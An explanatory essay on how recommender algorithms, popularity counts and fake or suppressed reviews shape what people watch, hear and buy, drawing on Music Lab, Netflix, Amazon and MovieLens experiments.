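# How recommendation algorithms and manipulated reviews change what people watch, hear and buy

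## How recommendations and reviews reach a choice

A recommender system is software that predicts what a person will choose or like and uses the prediction to select and order what they see. Netflix uses one to arrange its home page, Spotify to build playlists, and Amazon to choose which other products to show alongside a product. Ratings and reviews are opinions published by customers, viewers or critics, which a website usually combines into a score. Most large shops use both recommendations and reviews, and both attract people who want to manipulate them.

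### Two routes to a choice

Recommendations and rankings mostly determine which options a person sees and in what order, while reviews and ratings mostly affect what the person believes about an option they have already seen. An experiment at the travel site Expedia separates these two effects. Expedia randomized the order of its listings, and Ursu (2018) found in *The Power of Rankings* that position changed which offers people looked at, but had no effect on which of those offers they bought. A higher position saved customers some searching, which Ursu values at $1.92 per position on average, but it didn't make the offer seem better.

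Recommender systems can also change what people believe about a product, and reviews can change how visible it is. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes software that picks the "evidence" beside each title, including which image to use and whether to mention that a film won an Oscar or that it resembles something the member just watched. Good reviews raise sales, and because shops rank products partly by sales, they also raise a product's rank. The higher rank brings in more buyers, some of whom leave reviews. Someone who pays for good reviews therefore gains visibility as well.

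A fake review misrepresents who wrote it or whether the writer used the product, or gives a verdict that somebody bought. Amazon sellers can buy fake reviews in an organised market. If a product has 40 honest reviews averaging 3.6 stars, buying 20 five-star reviews raises its average to 4.07. Sixteen would be enough to reach 4.0, which matters wherever shoppers filter out anything below four stars. The same 20 reviews would raise a product with 1,000 reviews from 3.6 to only 3.63, so new and obscure products have the most to gain.

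Review suppression means hiding, blocking or deterring negative reviews so that the remaining ones mislead. It can raise the average rating further than adding fake reviews, with less work. If ten of the 40 honest reviews gave one star, deleting them raises the average from 3.6 to 4.47 (134 stars over 30 reviews), even though every remaining review is genuine.

### Predicting taste from other people's choices

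The best-known recommendation method is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. Here is a toy example with four viewers and five films, rated from one to five stars.

| | Alien | Blade Runner | Amélie | Notting Hill | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| Omar | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ines | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
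| Paul | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Ruth hasn't seen *Dune*. On the other four films, Paul's ratings differ from hers by an average of a quarter of a star, Omar's by three quarters, and Ines's by three stars. The simplest method averages the *Dune* ratings of Ruth's two nearest neighbours, Paul and Omar, and predicts that she would give it 4.5. The average from everyone who rated the film is 3.67. The calculation uses only ratings, with no information about the films themselves, so the same method works for kettles or songs.

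Collaborative filtering can't make predictions for a viewer or film with no recorded ratings or views. This is called the cold start problem. Netflix asks new members to pick a few titles they like, and if they skip this step, it starts them with a "diverse and popular" set.

Real grids of ratings are almost entirely blank. In one research sample of 3,000 users and 3,667 films, people had rated about 6% of the possible pairs, which is dense for the field. Matrix factorization handles the gaps by describing each person and each item with a short list of numbers learned from past choices. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) says these lists typically hold 20 to 100 numbers, and it starts its predictions from averages. If films in general get 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than most, and a viewer called Joe rates 0.3 below most people,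 the first guess for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The software then accounts for Joe's own tastes by multiplying his list by the film's list, number by number, and adding up the products.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, which happen to correspond to spectacle and romance. *Titanic* has 0.5 and 1.0, and Joe has 0.6 and −0.8. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.5 and lower the prediction to 3.4.

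Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. The software adjusts them until its predictions fit the ratings people did give, with a penalty on large values to keep it from memorising the data. When Koren and colleagues applied this method to Netflix ratings, one of the two strongest dimensions ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Netflix has since moved to newer methods, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) compares the current system with matrix factorization as an older benchmark.

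Star ratings have become a minor input to recommendations. Services learn mostly from what people play, click and buy, and how long they stay. These measures of use are called engagement, which is not the same as satisfaction. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give the example of Netflix describing its titles more accurately. Members might skip some titles they would otherwise have played and take longer to choose, but end up happier with their choice. If Netflix measured success by time to first play, the change would count as a failure.

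### Popularity bias and the feedback loop

Recommender systems tend to favour popular items because they have more data on them, a tendency known as popularity bias. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, sorted users of the film site MovieLens into three equal groups by their appetite for popular films and ran two standard collaborative filtering methods on their ratings. For the group least interested in popular films, the nearest-neighbour method recommended films that were, on average, 64% more popular than those in their own histories, compared with 20% for the group most interested in them. The least interested group also got the least accurate predictions, although the gap was modest (an average error of 0.80 stars against 0.72).

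Anime fans showed the same pattern. Niche music listeners also got the worst predictions, but the popularity measure didn't distinguish them from other listeners. Kowald attributes this to people replaying the same artists. These results come from stored data and two older algorithms, so we can't use them to judge how strong the bias is on a live service today.

How bad popularity bias looks depends on what the recommendations are compared with. Personalised ranking at Netflix spread viewing over more titles than a single list of hits would have. The same ranking can still push a fan of obscure documentaries towards bigger titles than they would have picked themselves. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), mostly from Amazon Music, argue for comparing recommendations with each person's own taste, since some listeners do want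 the hits. They also point out that streaming services generally pay creators by how much people consume, so the bias costs lesser-known artists money.

The bias can reinforce itself. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a cycle in which a system makes recommendations, collects people's responses, and retrains on them. The responses depend on what the system recommended, so it learns from choices it helped to cause.

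Training recommendation software on play counts can make a song look better simply because the software suggested it more often. Suppose two songs are equally good, in the sense that half the people who are suggested either one will play it. By luck, song A starts with 6 plays and song B with 4. The software gives 90 of the next 100 suggestions to A because it is ahead, and the other 10 to B. A gains 45 plays and B gains 5, so the totals are now 51 and 9, and A's share has risen from 60% to 85%. If the software is retrained on those totals, A will look like a far better song. But dividing each song's new plays by its suggestions gives one half for both.

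The remedy is to record what people saw as well as what they chose. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that Netflix had "a strong positive feedback loop" and that most of its models did not account for it. The loop also biases tests of new algorithms. If researchers judge a new algorithm by how well it predicts past choices that an old algorithm shaped, the test favours algorithms that resemble the old one, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017).

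Outsiders can rarely observe a real feedback loop for years, so much of the evidence comes from simulation. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used real Amazon and Last.fm histories to simulate two years of shopping and music listening, with eight recommender systems that were regularly retrained. In the Amazon data, the loop generally concentrated demand on fewer products. With one system, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.71 when simulated shoppers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them.

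Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each simulated shopper's consumption narrowed steadily over the months. I would give this result less weight, because the narrowing appeared at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero. Some of it must therefore come from the shoppers' own habits. The model makes these habits strong, since 40% of the options shoppers consider for themselves are things they already buy often.

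### Measuring how concentrated consumption is

The Herfindahl index (HHI), a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares of all items. A higher value means that fewer items take a larger share of the total. If three songs take 50%, 30% and 20% of all plays, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the shares shift to 40%, 30% and 30%, it falls to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, so listening is more evenly spread. With three songs, the index ranges from about 0.33 (equal shares) to 1 (one song gets every play).

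The index can differ depending on whether it is calculated for one person or for a group. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and aggregate diversity is how widely all users' combined consumption is spread over the catalogue. For example, suppose the figures above come from ten people who listen for the same amount of time and each split their listening 50/30/20 across the three songs. A personalised system then identifies each person's favourite, and now four people play only the first song, three only the second and three only the third.

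The combined shares have moved from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, and the index for the whole group has fallen from 0.38 to 0.34, so aggregate diversity has gone up. But every listener has gone from three songs to one, and their personal index has risen from 0.38 to 1. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found a similar pattern in a Spotify experiment with podcasts, while an earlier retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found roughly the reverse. Whether recommendations reduce diversity therefore depends on whether it is measured for each person or for the whole group.

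### What recommendations cause

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the Netflix recommender system "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed", with search accounting for the rest. This figure measures where viewing started, though people often read such figures as the share of viewing that recommendations caused. A member who already meant to watch a particular series and found it in the top row counts towards the 80%.

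Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to measure the gap between the clicks credited to Amazon's recommendations and the clicks those recommendations caused. In their example, a shopper comes for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. The click is credited to the recommender system, but someone buying gloves in November may well have searched for a hat anyway. "Customers who bought this also bought" systems have this problem built in, because they work by finding products that the same people already want.

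Their data covered nine months of browsing by 2.1 million users. They looked for products whose visits suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. Flat direct traffic suggests that nothing else had raised interest in the recommended products, so any extra clicks on them during the jump came from the recommendation. Across more than 4,000 such jumps, about 3% of the extra visitors clicked through to the recommended product. Applied to ordinary days, that rate accounts for only about a quarter of Amazon's recommendation clicks, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. Roughly 30% of all product page views came through recommendations, so recommendations caused about 8% of all views.

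The 8% is a rough estimate for Amazon more than a decade ago, and it covers page views, not purchases. The products with sudden jumps were more popular than most, and the method covered only one type of recommendation, which wasn't personalised. Sharma and colleagues think the figure is, if anything, too high, because shoppers would search harder on a site with no recommendations.

A randomised experiment can measure the effect of recommendations directly. The company randomly assigns people to two groups, shows recommendations to only one, and compares everything the two groups do. Random assignment spreads the people who would have bought the gloves anyway about evenly between the groups, so a difference in total activity beyond random variation comes from the recommendations. Belluf and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2012 with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. Recommendations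 raised page views per user by 5 to 9%, close to the Amazon estimate.

In an experiment on recommendations, comparing total viewing matters as much as assigning people at random. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that many changes at Netflix got members to watch more from one part of the page without raising overall viewing, because the new plays replaced plays from elsewhere. By their calculation, detecting a change of a tenth of a percentage point in how many members stay can take about two million people in each group. The result also depends on what the comparison group sees, and recommendations will look much more valuable against a random page than against a decent list of hits.

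### Three questions about human judgement

People worry that once software chooses the options, human judgement is no longer a separate input to the choice. That worry is hard to test in this form, but it contains three questions that evidence can answer.

Seeing a score can change the rating a person gives. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites earlier experiments which found that showing people a predicted rating moves their own rating towards it. Ratings also vary without this influence, since the same person will rate the same film differently on different days. The effect matters because reviews and ratings are supposed to be independent opinions, and collaborative filtering bases its recommendations on them. A bought five-star review could therefore raise a product's average directly and also raise the honest ratings that follow.

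*You Know What You Will Like* finds that MovieLens members predicted their own ratings of films they hadn't seen more accurately than recommender systems did. Members may have stuck to their guesses when they later rated the films, so the study also tests films that members had rated in the past and later reported as unseen. For those films, the guess came after the rating and could not have influenced it.

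Gomez-Uribe and Hunt trust intuition much less. They show two sets of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tend to prefer the set that looks more relevant, but the other set, which gives more weight to popularity, did better in Netflix's experiment. People can know their own taste and still guess wrong about which list will get millions of strangers to watch more. The test also measured engagement, so it doesn't show which list people would have been happier with.

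**Who makes the final choice?** On a Netflix home page, software selects which titles to show, but the member still chooses what to play. Barlacchi and colleagues treat control over the choice as a matter of degree and give their simulated shoppers an adoption rate, the probability that the next item comes from the recommended list. An AI shopping assistant, meaning an AI system that searches for, compares, recommends or buys products for a person, can raise that rate to 1. It can also combine the effects of recommendations and reviews, since the same software decides which products to consider and how to interpret their reviews, and the buyer may never see those products or reviews.

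## Experiments that showed people false popularity and false scores

A song may become a hit because listeners like it or because early buyers made it easy to notice. Sales figures can't separate these explanations, since each song has only one sales history. Researchers try to separate them by running the same market several times and comparing the results, or by showing people made-up popularity counts or scores.

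### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could hear 48 songs by unknown bands and download them free. Most of the 14,341 participants came from an American site for teenagers. To keep the songs unfamiliar, the researchers sampled bands from a music-hosting site and dropped those that toured widely or already had a following. A student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. Asking visitors which bands they knew would have been unreliable, since 14% said they had heard of a band that didn't exist.

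Each visitor clicked on song titles, listened, rated each song from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so if a song did well in one world and badly in another, the cause had to be luck and people's reactions to each other's choices.

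The researchers also used the independent group to measure a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see what anyone else had chosen. This share reflects the song's appeal to those participants, and a music critic might rank the songs quite differently.

The experiment ran twice, with different visitors. In one run, the songs appeared on a grid in random order. In the other, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, ordered from most to least downloaded, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

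Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the downloads were. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in a song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song that took 7% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 1% in a third would score 4 percentage points. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results.

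| | Independent group | Eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Gini coefficient, sorted chart | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Average gap in a song's share, random grid | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Average gap in a song's share, sorted chart | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, a song's average share is 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 percentage points between two worlds is large. For the independent group, the gap is measured between two random halves of the group.

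Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share, because a good song could win narrowly or by a wide margin.

However, the sorted chart both displayed the counts and put popular songs where people would see them first. Krumme and colleagues found that visitors clicked more on songs near the top of the column even in the independent group, where the order was random. So it's unclear how much of the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to 0.51 came from people trusting other people's choices and how much from people starting at the top. The share of female visitors also differed, at 36% in the grid run and 74% in the chart run, but Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

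Krumme and colleagues also separated the decision to play a song from the decision to download it after hearing it. They argue that the download counts affected only the decision to play. To test this, they simulated a market in which a song's chance of being played depended on its title, position and download count, while its chance of being downloaded after a play stayed fixed. The simulated chart had a Gini coefficient of 0.52 and an average gap of 1.2 points, very close to the real one.

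This resembles Ursu's result at Expedia, where position changed which offers people looked at but not which of those they bought. The evidence for Music Lab is less direct. Krumme and colleagues tuned the strength of the social signal in their simulation to fit the same totals that the simulation then reproduced. They also show practically no correlation between a song's ability to attract plays and its ability to turn plays into downloads, but that result comes from the independent group, who saw no counts.

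### Turning the chart upside down

The download counts in Music Lab were true, even when luck had shaped them. Salganik and Watts (2008) showed some people false counts in a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let visitors build up a genuine ranking, then inverted it in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on for all 24 pairs. After that, real downloads were added to the false counts.

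For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs with inflated counts attracted downloads that kept them popular, and most demoted songs stayed unpopular, though the very best recovered in the long run. In the inverted worlds, popularity tracked quality less closely and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

The loss of downloads makes sense if counts mainly affect which songs people play. Suppose half the people who hear a good song download it, but only a fifth of those who hear a poor one do. If 80 of 100 plays go to the good song under an accurate chart, the good song gets 40 downloads and the poor one gets 4, for a total of 44. If the chart is inverted, the good song gets 10 downloads from 20 plays and the poor one gets 16 from 80, for a total of 26. The poor song now has more real downloads, although nobody's opinion of either song has changed.

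### Random first votes

A score can also change how people judge something they have already read. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a Reddit-like news site where users vote each other's comments up or down. Over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with a false positive vote, a false negative vote or no vote. Random assignment was necessary because, as Aral told MIT News in *How online ratings affect your judgment*, it is otherwise hard to tell whether a high score comes from quality or from the influence of earlier votes.

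*Social Influence Bias*, published in *Science* in 2013, reported that a false positive vote on a comment made further positive votes 32% more likely, and that these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 50 of every 1,000 readers would have voted for a comment anyway, 66 would do so after a false vote.

False negative votes attracted more negative votes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of such experiments, notes that they also drew extra positive votes, as if users were correcting an unfair score. The net effect was slightly positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

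Muchnik and colleagues concluded that changed opinions and greater turnout both contributed to this. Comments with a false vote of either kind received more votes in total, and because users of the site generally preferred voting up to voting down, more voting raises the average score even if no reader thinks better of the comment. The herding also varied by topic and by whether readers were looking at comments by friends or by enemies.

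A manipulator of this site would have gained by boosting their own comments but gained almost nothing by voting down a rival's. The same may not be true of shops. Readers can easily offset a single vote against a stranger's comment, but a shopper who sees ten one-star reviews of a kettle can just buy a different kettle.

### False predicted ratings

Recommender systems often display a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this 4.2 stars". If the prediction changes the rating the person later gives, that rating partly reflects the system's own influence.

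Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring. People estimating a number start from one they have just seen and adjust too little. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

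In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens members to rate films they had rated before, and for some films showed predictions that were deliberately too high or too low. The new ratings moved towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate, even though members tended to notice that the altered predictions were poor.

Television allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can make everyone watch the same programme. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports two such laboratory studies, in which viewers rated the programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings again moved towards the system's rating. A third study used jokes, which are short enough for each participant to rate many of them, and found that the shift in people's ratings grew linearly with the gap between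 the displayed rating and the system's real prediction.

The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was. This suggests that they treated the prediction as evidence about their own taste, rather than just moving towards whatever number they had seen, as with the wheel of fortune. Treating a prediction this way is reasonable when it is genuine.

This matters when companies test their software. Suppose a viewer would otherwise give a programme four stars, sees a prediction of two, and reports 3.5. The prediction was wrong by two stars, but the measured error is only 1.5. The 3.5 then becomes training data, so the software will underestimate how much the viewer liked the programme.

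*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether false ratings also change how much people will pay. Participants saw a random star rating for each song, which they believed was a prediction based on their own taste, and then said how much they would pay for the song. According to the researchers' summary, which Low (2018) reposted on the blog The Lowdown, each extra star raised the price people would pay by 12% to 17% on average. The effect also appeared when the researchers added errors to a real system's predictions.

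The three pricing experiments had only 169 participants, all college students, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the last experiment, the researchers made everyone listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, so that no one would rely on a rating just because they hadn't heard the song. The random ratings still affected the prices people named.

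The timing of the false number determines what each experiment can show. Music Lab's visitors saw the counts before choosing what to play, so the counts could have changed downloads just by changing which songs people heard. The television viewers all watched the same thing, so the false number could change only their opinion of it.

These results seem to conflict with Krumme and colleagues' claim that the counts in Music Lab didn't change what people thought of a song once they had heard it. One possible explanation is that a count of strangers' downloads is weaker evidence about a person's own taste than a prediction presented as personal. Another is that a download is a yes-or-no decision, while star ratings and prices can reflect a small change in liking. Someone who likes a song 10% more because of its rating may still not want to download it.

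### Whether false popularity lasts

If people follow an option that falsely appears to be the most popular, it gains real followers and its lead grows. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt accepts that this happens but thinks the effect usually wears off. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he argues that an inferior option can keep its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

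Suppose 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but by accident 95% of the early choices went to A. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. The false lead has raised the share of newcomers choosing A far above 15%, but 55% is still below 95%, so A's overall share falls. The next people then see a weaker signal, and fewer of them choose A. Under this rule, A's share keeps falling towards 15%.

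Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies and found that the response was always weaker than the signal that produced it. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, 37% of answers followed a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer, but this fell to 9% when one other person gave the right answer. On Kickstarter, projects that got four donations from the experimenters later attracted about eight times as many donations as projects that got none, but the difference between getting four donations and getting one was not statistically significant.

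Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see the process finish. The 5,068 participants, recruited on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, chose between the two options in seven pairs of items, including wallpapers, artworks, songs and fictional presidential candidates. A control group saw no counts of other people's choices, and its own choices showed which option most people preferred. The main group saw counts that began with a false lead for the less popular option, at least 100 choices to no more than nine.

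The first 100 people who saw the false counts chose the option falsely shown as leading about half the time, compared with 31% to 41% in the control group. Later participants chose it less often, and in all seven pairs the better-liked option eventually took the lead and kept it.

False leaders took a while to lose their lead. As a rough illustration, suppose a false leader starts with 120 of 130 fake choices, then gets half of the next 100 real ones, 45% of the 100 after that, and 40% from then on. It stays ahead in the running total until about 700 people have chosen, more than five times the number of fake choices. Van de Rijt acknowledges that someone who controls the counts could profit in the meantime. A person who buys streams for a new single or reviews for a new gadget may need the lead only in those early weeks.

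Van de Rijt also argues that the rankings in Music Lab were correcting over time. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking in each half with the independent group's ranking. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the random grid, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 that a group choosing purely on quality would have reached.

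The sorted chart is less convincing. The correlation there rose on average from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a group choosing on quality, and it fell in one world. Results from the inverted chart were also mixed. Among the later visitors, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, although in the second world the best song, which had started at the bottom of the page, only drew level with the worst.

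A song can also recover its rank without recovering its share of the market. Van de Rijt's argument is about rank, and he accepts that social influence makes popular songs more popular than their quality warrants. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the sorted chart to 100,000 plays, the average gap between worlds was still 0.83 percentage points, compared with 0.005 without social influence. That gap would matter to a band whose income depends on plays, even if its song ended up in the right place on the chart.

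Another part of van de Rijt's experiment showed the most important limit on self-correction. Each of 550 participants saw only the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the site automatically recorded it as the new participant's choice. The table shows how often people chose the option that most of the control group had rejected.

| Choice | No counts | False counts, both options visible | False counts, limited options |
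|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Election candidates | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Environmental policies | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

The false counts made little difference over the whole run when people could see both options. When options were limited, the false leader kept its lead permanently in the last two cases, because fewer and fewer people got the chance to choose the alternative. Van de Rijt concludes that a bad option is more likely to stay on top because people can't easily reach the alternatives than because they blindly copy each other. Recommender systems and ranked lists affect how easily people can reach alternatives. However, an ordinary ranked list still lets people scroll, as Music Lab's chart did,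 so it restricts choice much less than this experiment did.

Van de Rijt and three co-authors have since revised this picture in *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which shows that a false lead can last if people react strongly to which option is ahead, however narrowly. The worse option's chance of being chosen jumps when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If that jump is larger than the difference in appeal, meaning how much more often people choose the better option when both are equally popular, the worse option can stay ahead indefinitely.

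Suppose that when two options are tied, people choose the better one 55% of the time and the worse one 45%, a difference of 10 points. If moving from just behind to just ahead raises an option's chances by 20 points, the worse option's chances go from 35% to 55% when it takes the lead, so its lead grows. If the difference in appeal were 30 points, the worse option would get only 45% even when slightly ahead, and it would soon fall behind again.

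Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this against three earlier experiments in which people in separate worlds chose between two options. The worse option could lock in when the jump exceeded the difference in appeal, but rarely did otherwise. They note that a website can create the jump itself by emphasising the options' rank. If it puts the leading option at the top of the page, that option appears there whether it leads by one vote or a thousand.

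### When people want different things

A crowd can correct itself only if there is a better option to return to. In van de Rijt's experiment, the better option was whichever one most of the control group chose. Up to 41% of people preferred the other one, so settling on the majority's favourite was not a correction for them.

In *Beyond the Stars* (2025), Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto set up an online market for quizzes. Participants could pay £1.70 to take one of two quizzes about celebrities and earn £0.45 per correct answer, or do a dull counting task for no extra money. In some markets one quiz was easier, so everyone was better off taking it. In others, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50, the only two age groups in the experiment. Participants entered one at a time, 30 to a market, and rated the quiz they took. Later arrivals saw the average rating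 and the number of ratings.

Ratings raised people's earnings when one quiz was easier, but made no difference to average earnings when the best quiz depended on age. In the second case, the first few participants influenced what the rest chose. If most of them happened to be young, the quiz for young people got the early ratings, and older participants then chose the wrong quiz. All of these ratings were genuine, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on star ratings to choose a film or an album.

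Bohren and colleagues tested several remedies. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five made the outcomes less dependent on who came first, but didn't raise average earnings. Showing the ratings of younger and older participants separately did raise earnings, and a personal recommendation based on age and a few other characteristics worked about as well. In such markets, collaborative filtering has an advantage over a single average score.

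Popularity counts may also affect what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants took turns picking one of 12 small images, changing between 1 and 24 of its pixels, and adding the result to the market. Only some saw how often earlier participants had picked each image. As the title indicates, the counts held back new ideas.

### False popularity outside the laboratory

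Most of these experiments used unfamiliar songs, free comments or invented products, about which people had little other information. *Culling the herd* (2016) instead used films on a commercial video-on-demand service, where customers paid to watch and had often already heard of the films. The researchers moved films up or down a list ranked by likes. The false positions influenced viewers, but later likes fairly quickly returned the films to roughly their earlier places. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happened because customers had outside information about the films. If so, a well-known film's ranking would be harder to manipulate than a debut album's.

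Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, found even less effect among software developers. They chose 100 packages at random from 622 newly released for the programming language Python. People they knew gave each of the 100 a "star" on GitHub, a code-sharing site where stars work like likes. For 25 of the packages they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. The median package with bought stars ended up 69 stars ahead of the untreated packages, and the median among the other 75 ended up 19 ahead. Three months later, Shen and Sood could detect no effect on downloads.

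In another experiment they ran a script that downloaded randomly chosen packages over and over, which raised the median download count from about 20 to 100. This had no detectable effect on later downloads either.

Developers have good reason to look past a star count, because a bad package can break their own software. They can also read its documentation and see how actively its authors maintain it, and many know that stars are for sale. But knowing that a signal is fake may not be enough to stop people from following it. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a 2025 game experiment, players followed the majority even when they knew the other players were bots.

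Shen and Sood caution that their experiments were too small to detect subtle effects, and that a few dozen stars may be too few to impress anyone. Even a small effect could matter for malicious software, because an attacker might need only one large company to install the package. They also found that packages with more human downloads tend to get more of them later, which a seller of fake downloads would cite as evidence that buying them works. But when Shen and Sood added downloads themselves, they saw no increase in later human downloads.

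## MovieLens and Netflix: how much recommendations change what people watch

The experiments with false counts and scores don't show what ordinary recommendations do. To measure that, researchers have to change the recommendations on a working service while people are choosing what to watch. They have done this at Netflix and at MovieLens, a free site where a university lab predicts members' film ratings but doesn't show any films. The economist Guy Aridor is an author of all the experiments and models below, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

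### Reminding people of a film and recommending it

A recommendation tells a person that a film exists and that they would probably like it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tried to measure these two effects separately on MovieLens.

For each member, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split the list into consecutive groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a recommendation set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a control set. Each member therefore had three sets of 250 films that suited their taste about equally well. The experiment compares films for the same person, so differences between people don't matter.

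When members came back to the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the recommendation and exposure-only sets. Members said whether they had seen each film and, if they hadn't, what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The survey left out the site's own prediction, so it made members think about a film without telling them that the site thought they would like it. Members then reached the home page, where the eight "top picks" came only from the recommendation set. Control films appeared in neither the survey nor the top picks.

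The researchers invited 4,572 active members, and 1,006 of them stayed long enough to be counted. The plan is public as *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, 2021). Its citation is dated 14 May 2021, about six weeks after the researchers selected the first members and more than five months before they stopped collecting data.

MovieLens doesn't stream anything, so the researchers had to rely on what members reported. Their stricter count includes a film only if the member had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a rough date for watching it. The looser count includes any new rating. The table shows the share of films that members watched.

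| Count | Control | Exposure only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, groups of three in which members saw at least one film | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Stricter, all 750 films | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Looser, groups of three in which members saw at least one film | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The effect looks smaller across all 750 films in the recommendation set because most of them never appeared on anyone's home page. The looser count shows a bigger effect of exposure, but that may only be because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen years ago.

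On the stricter count, the survey alone hardly changed what people watched. Recommending a film roughly doubled the chance that they watched it, but this added only about one viewing for every 55 films.

Some of the gap between exposure and recommendation could come from how long people saw the films. A poster in a survey was gone in a few seconds, but the top picks stayed on the home page until the member completed the next survey, and members could click on them to read more. A change in what people believe about a film would be better evidence that recommendations inform them, so the researchers asked about the same films again in the next survey.

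They found that, on average, recommending a film neither made members surer of their expected rating nor moved that rating closer to the site's prediction. There was an effect only for films members had been very unsure about, and it was small. For someone as unsure as the scale allowed, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about a twentieth of a star towards the prediction. The anchoring experiments found larger shifts, but in ratings of things people had already seen or heard. Aridor and colleagues point out that their test is biased against finding an effect, because the members most persuaded by a recommendation would have watched the film before the next survey and dropped out of the comparison.

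Recommendations had a much clearer effect on whether people looked up a film. They raised the share of films whose details page a member opened from 1.2% to 5.7%, while the survey alone made no difference. Members who opened the page became more certain, and their expected rating ended up almost a fifth of a star closer to the prediction, over three times the direct effect of the recommendation. But members chose whether to open the page, so some may already have been leaning towards the film.

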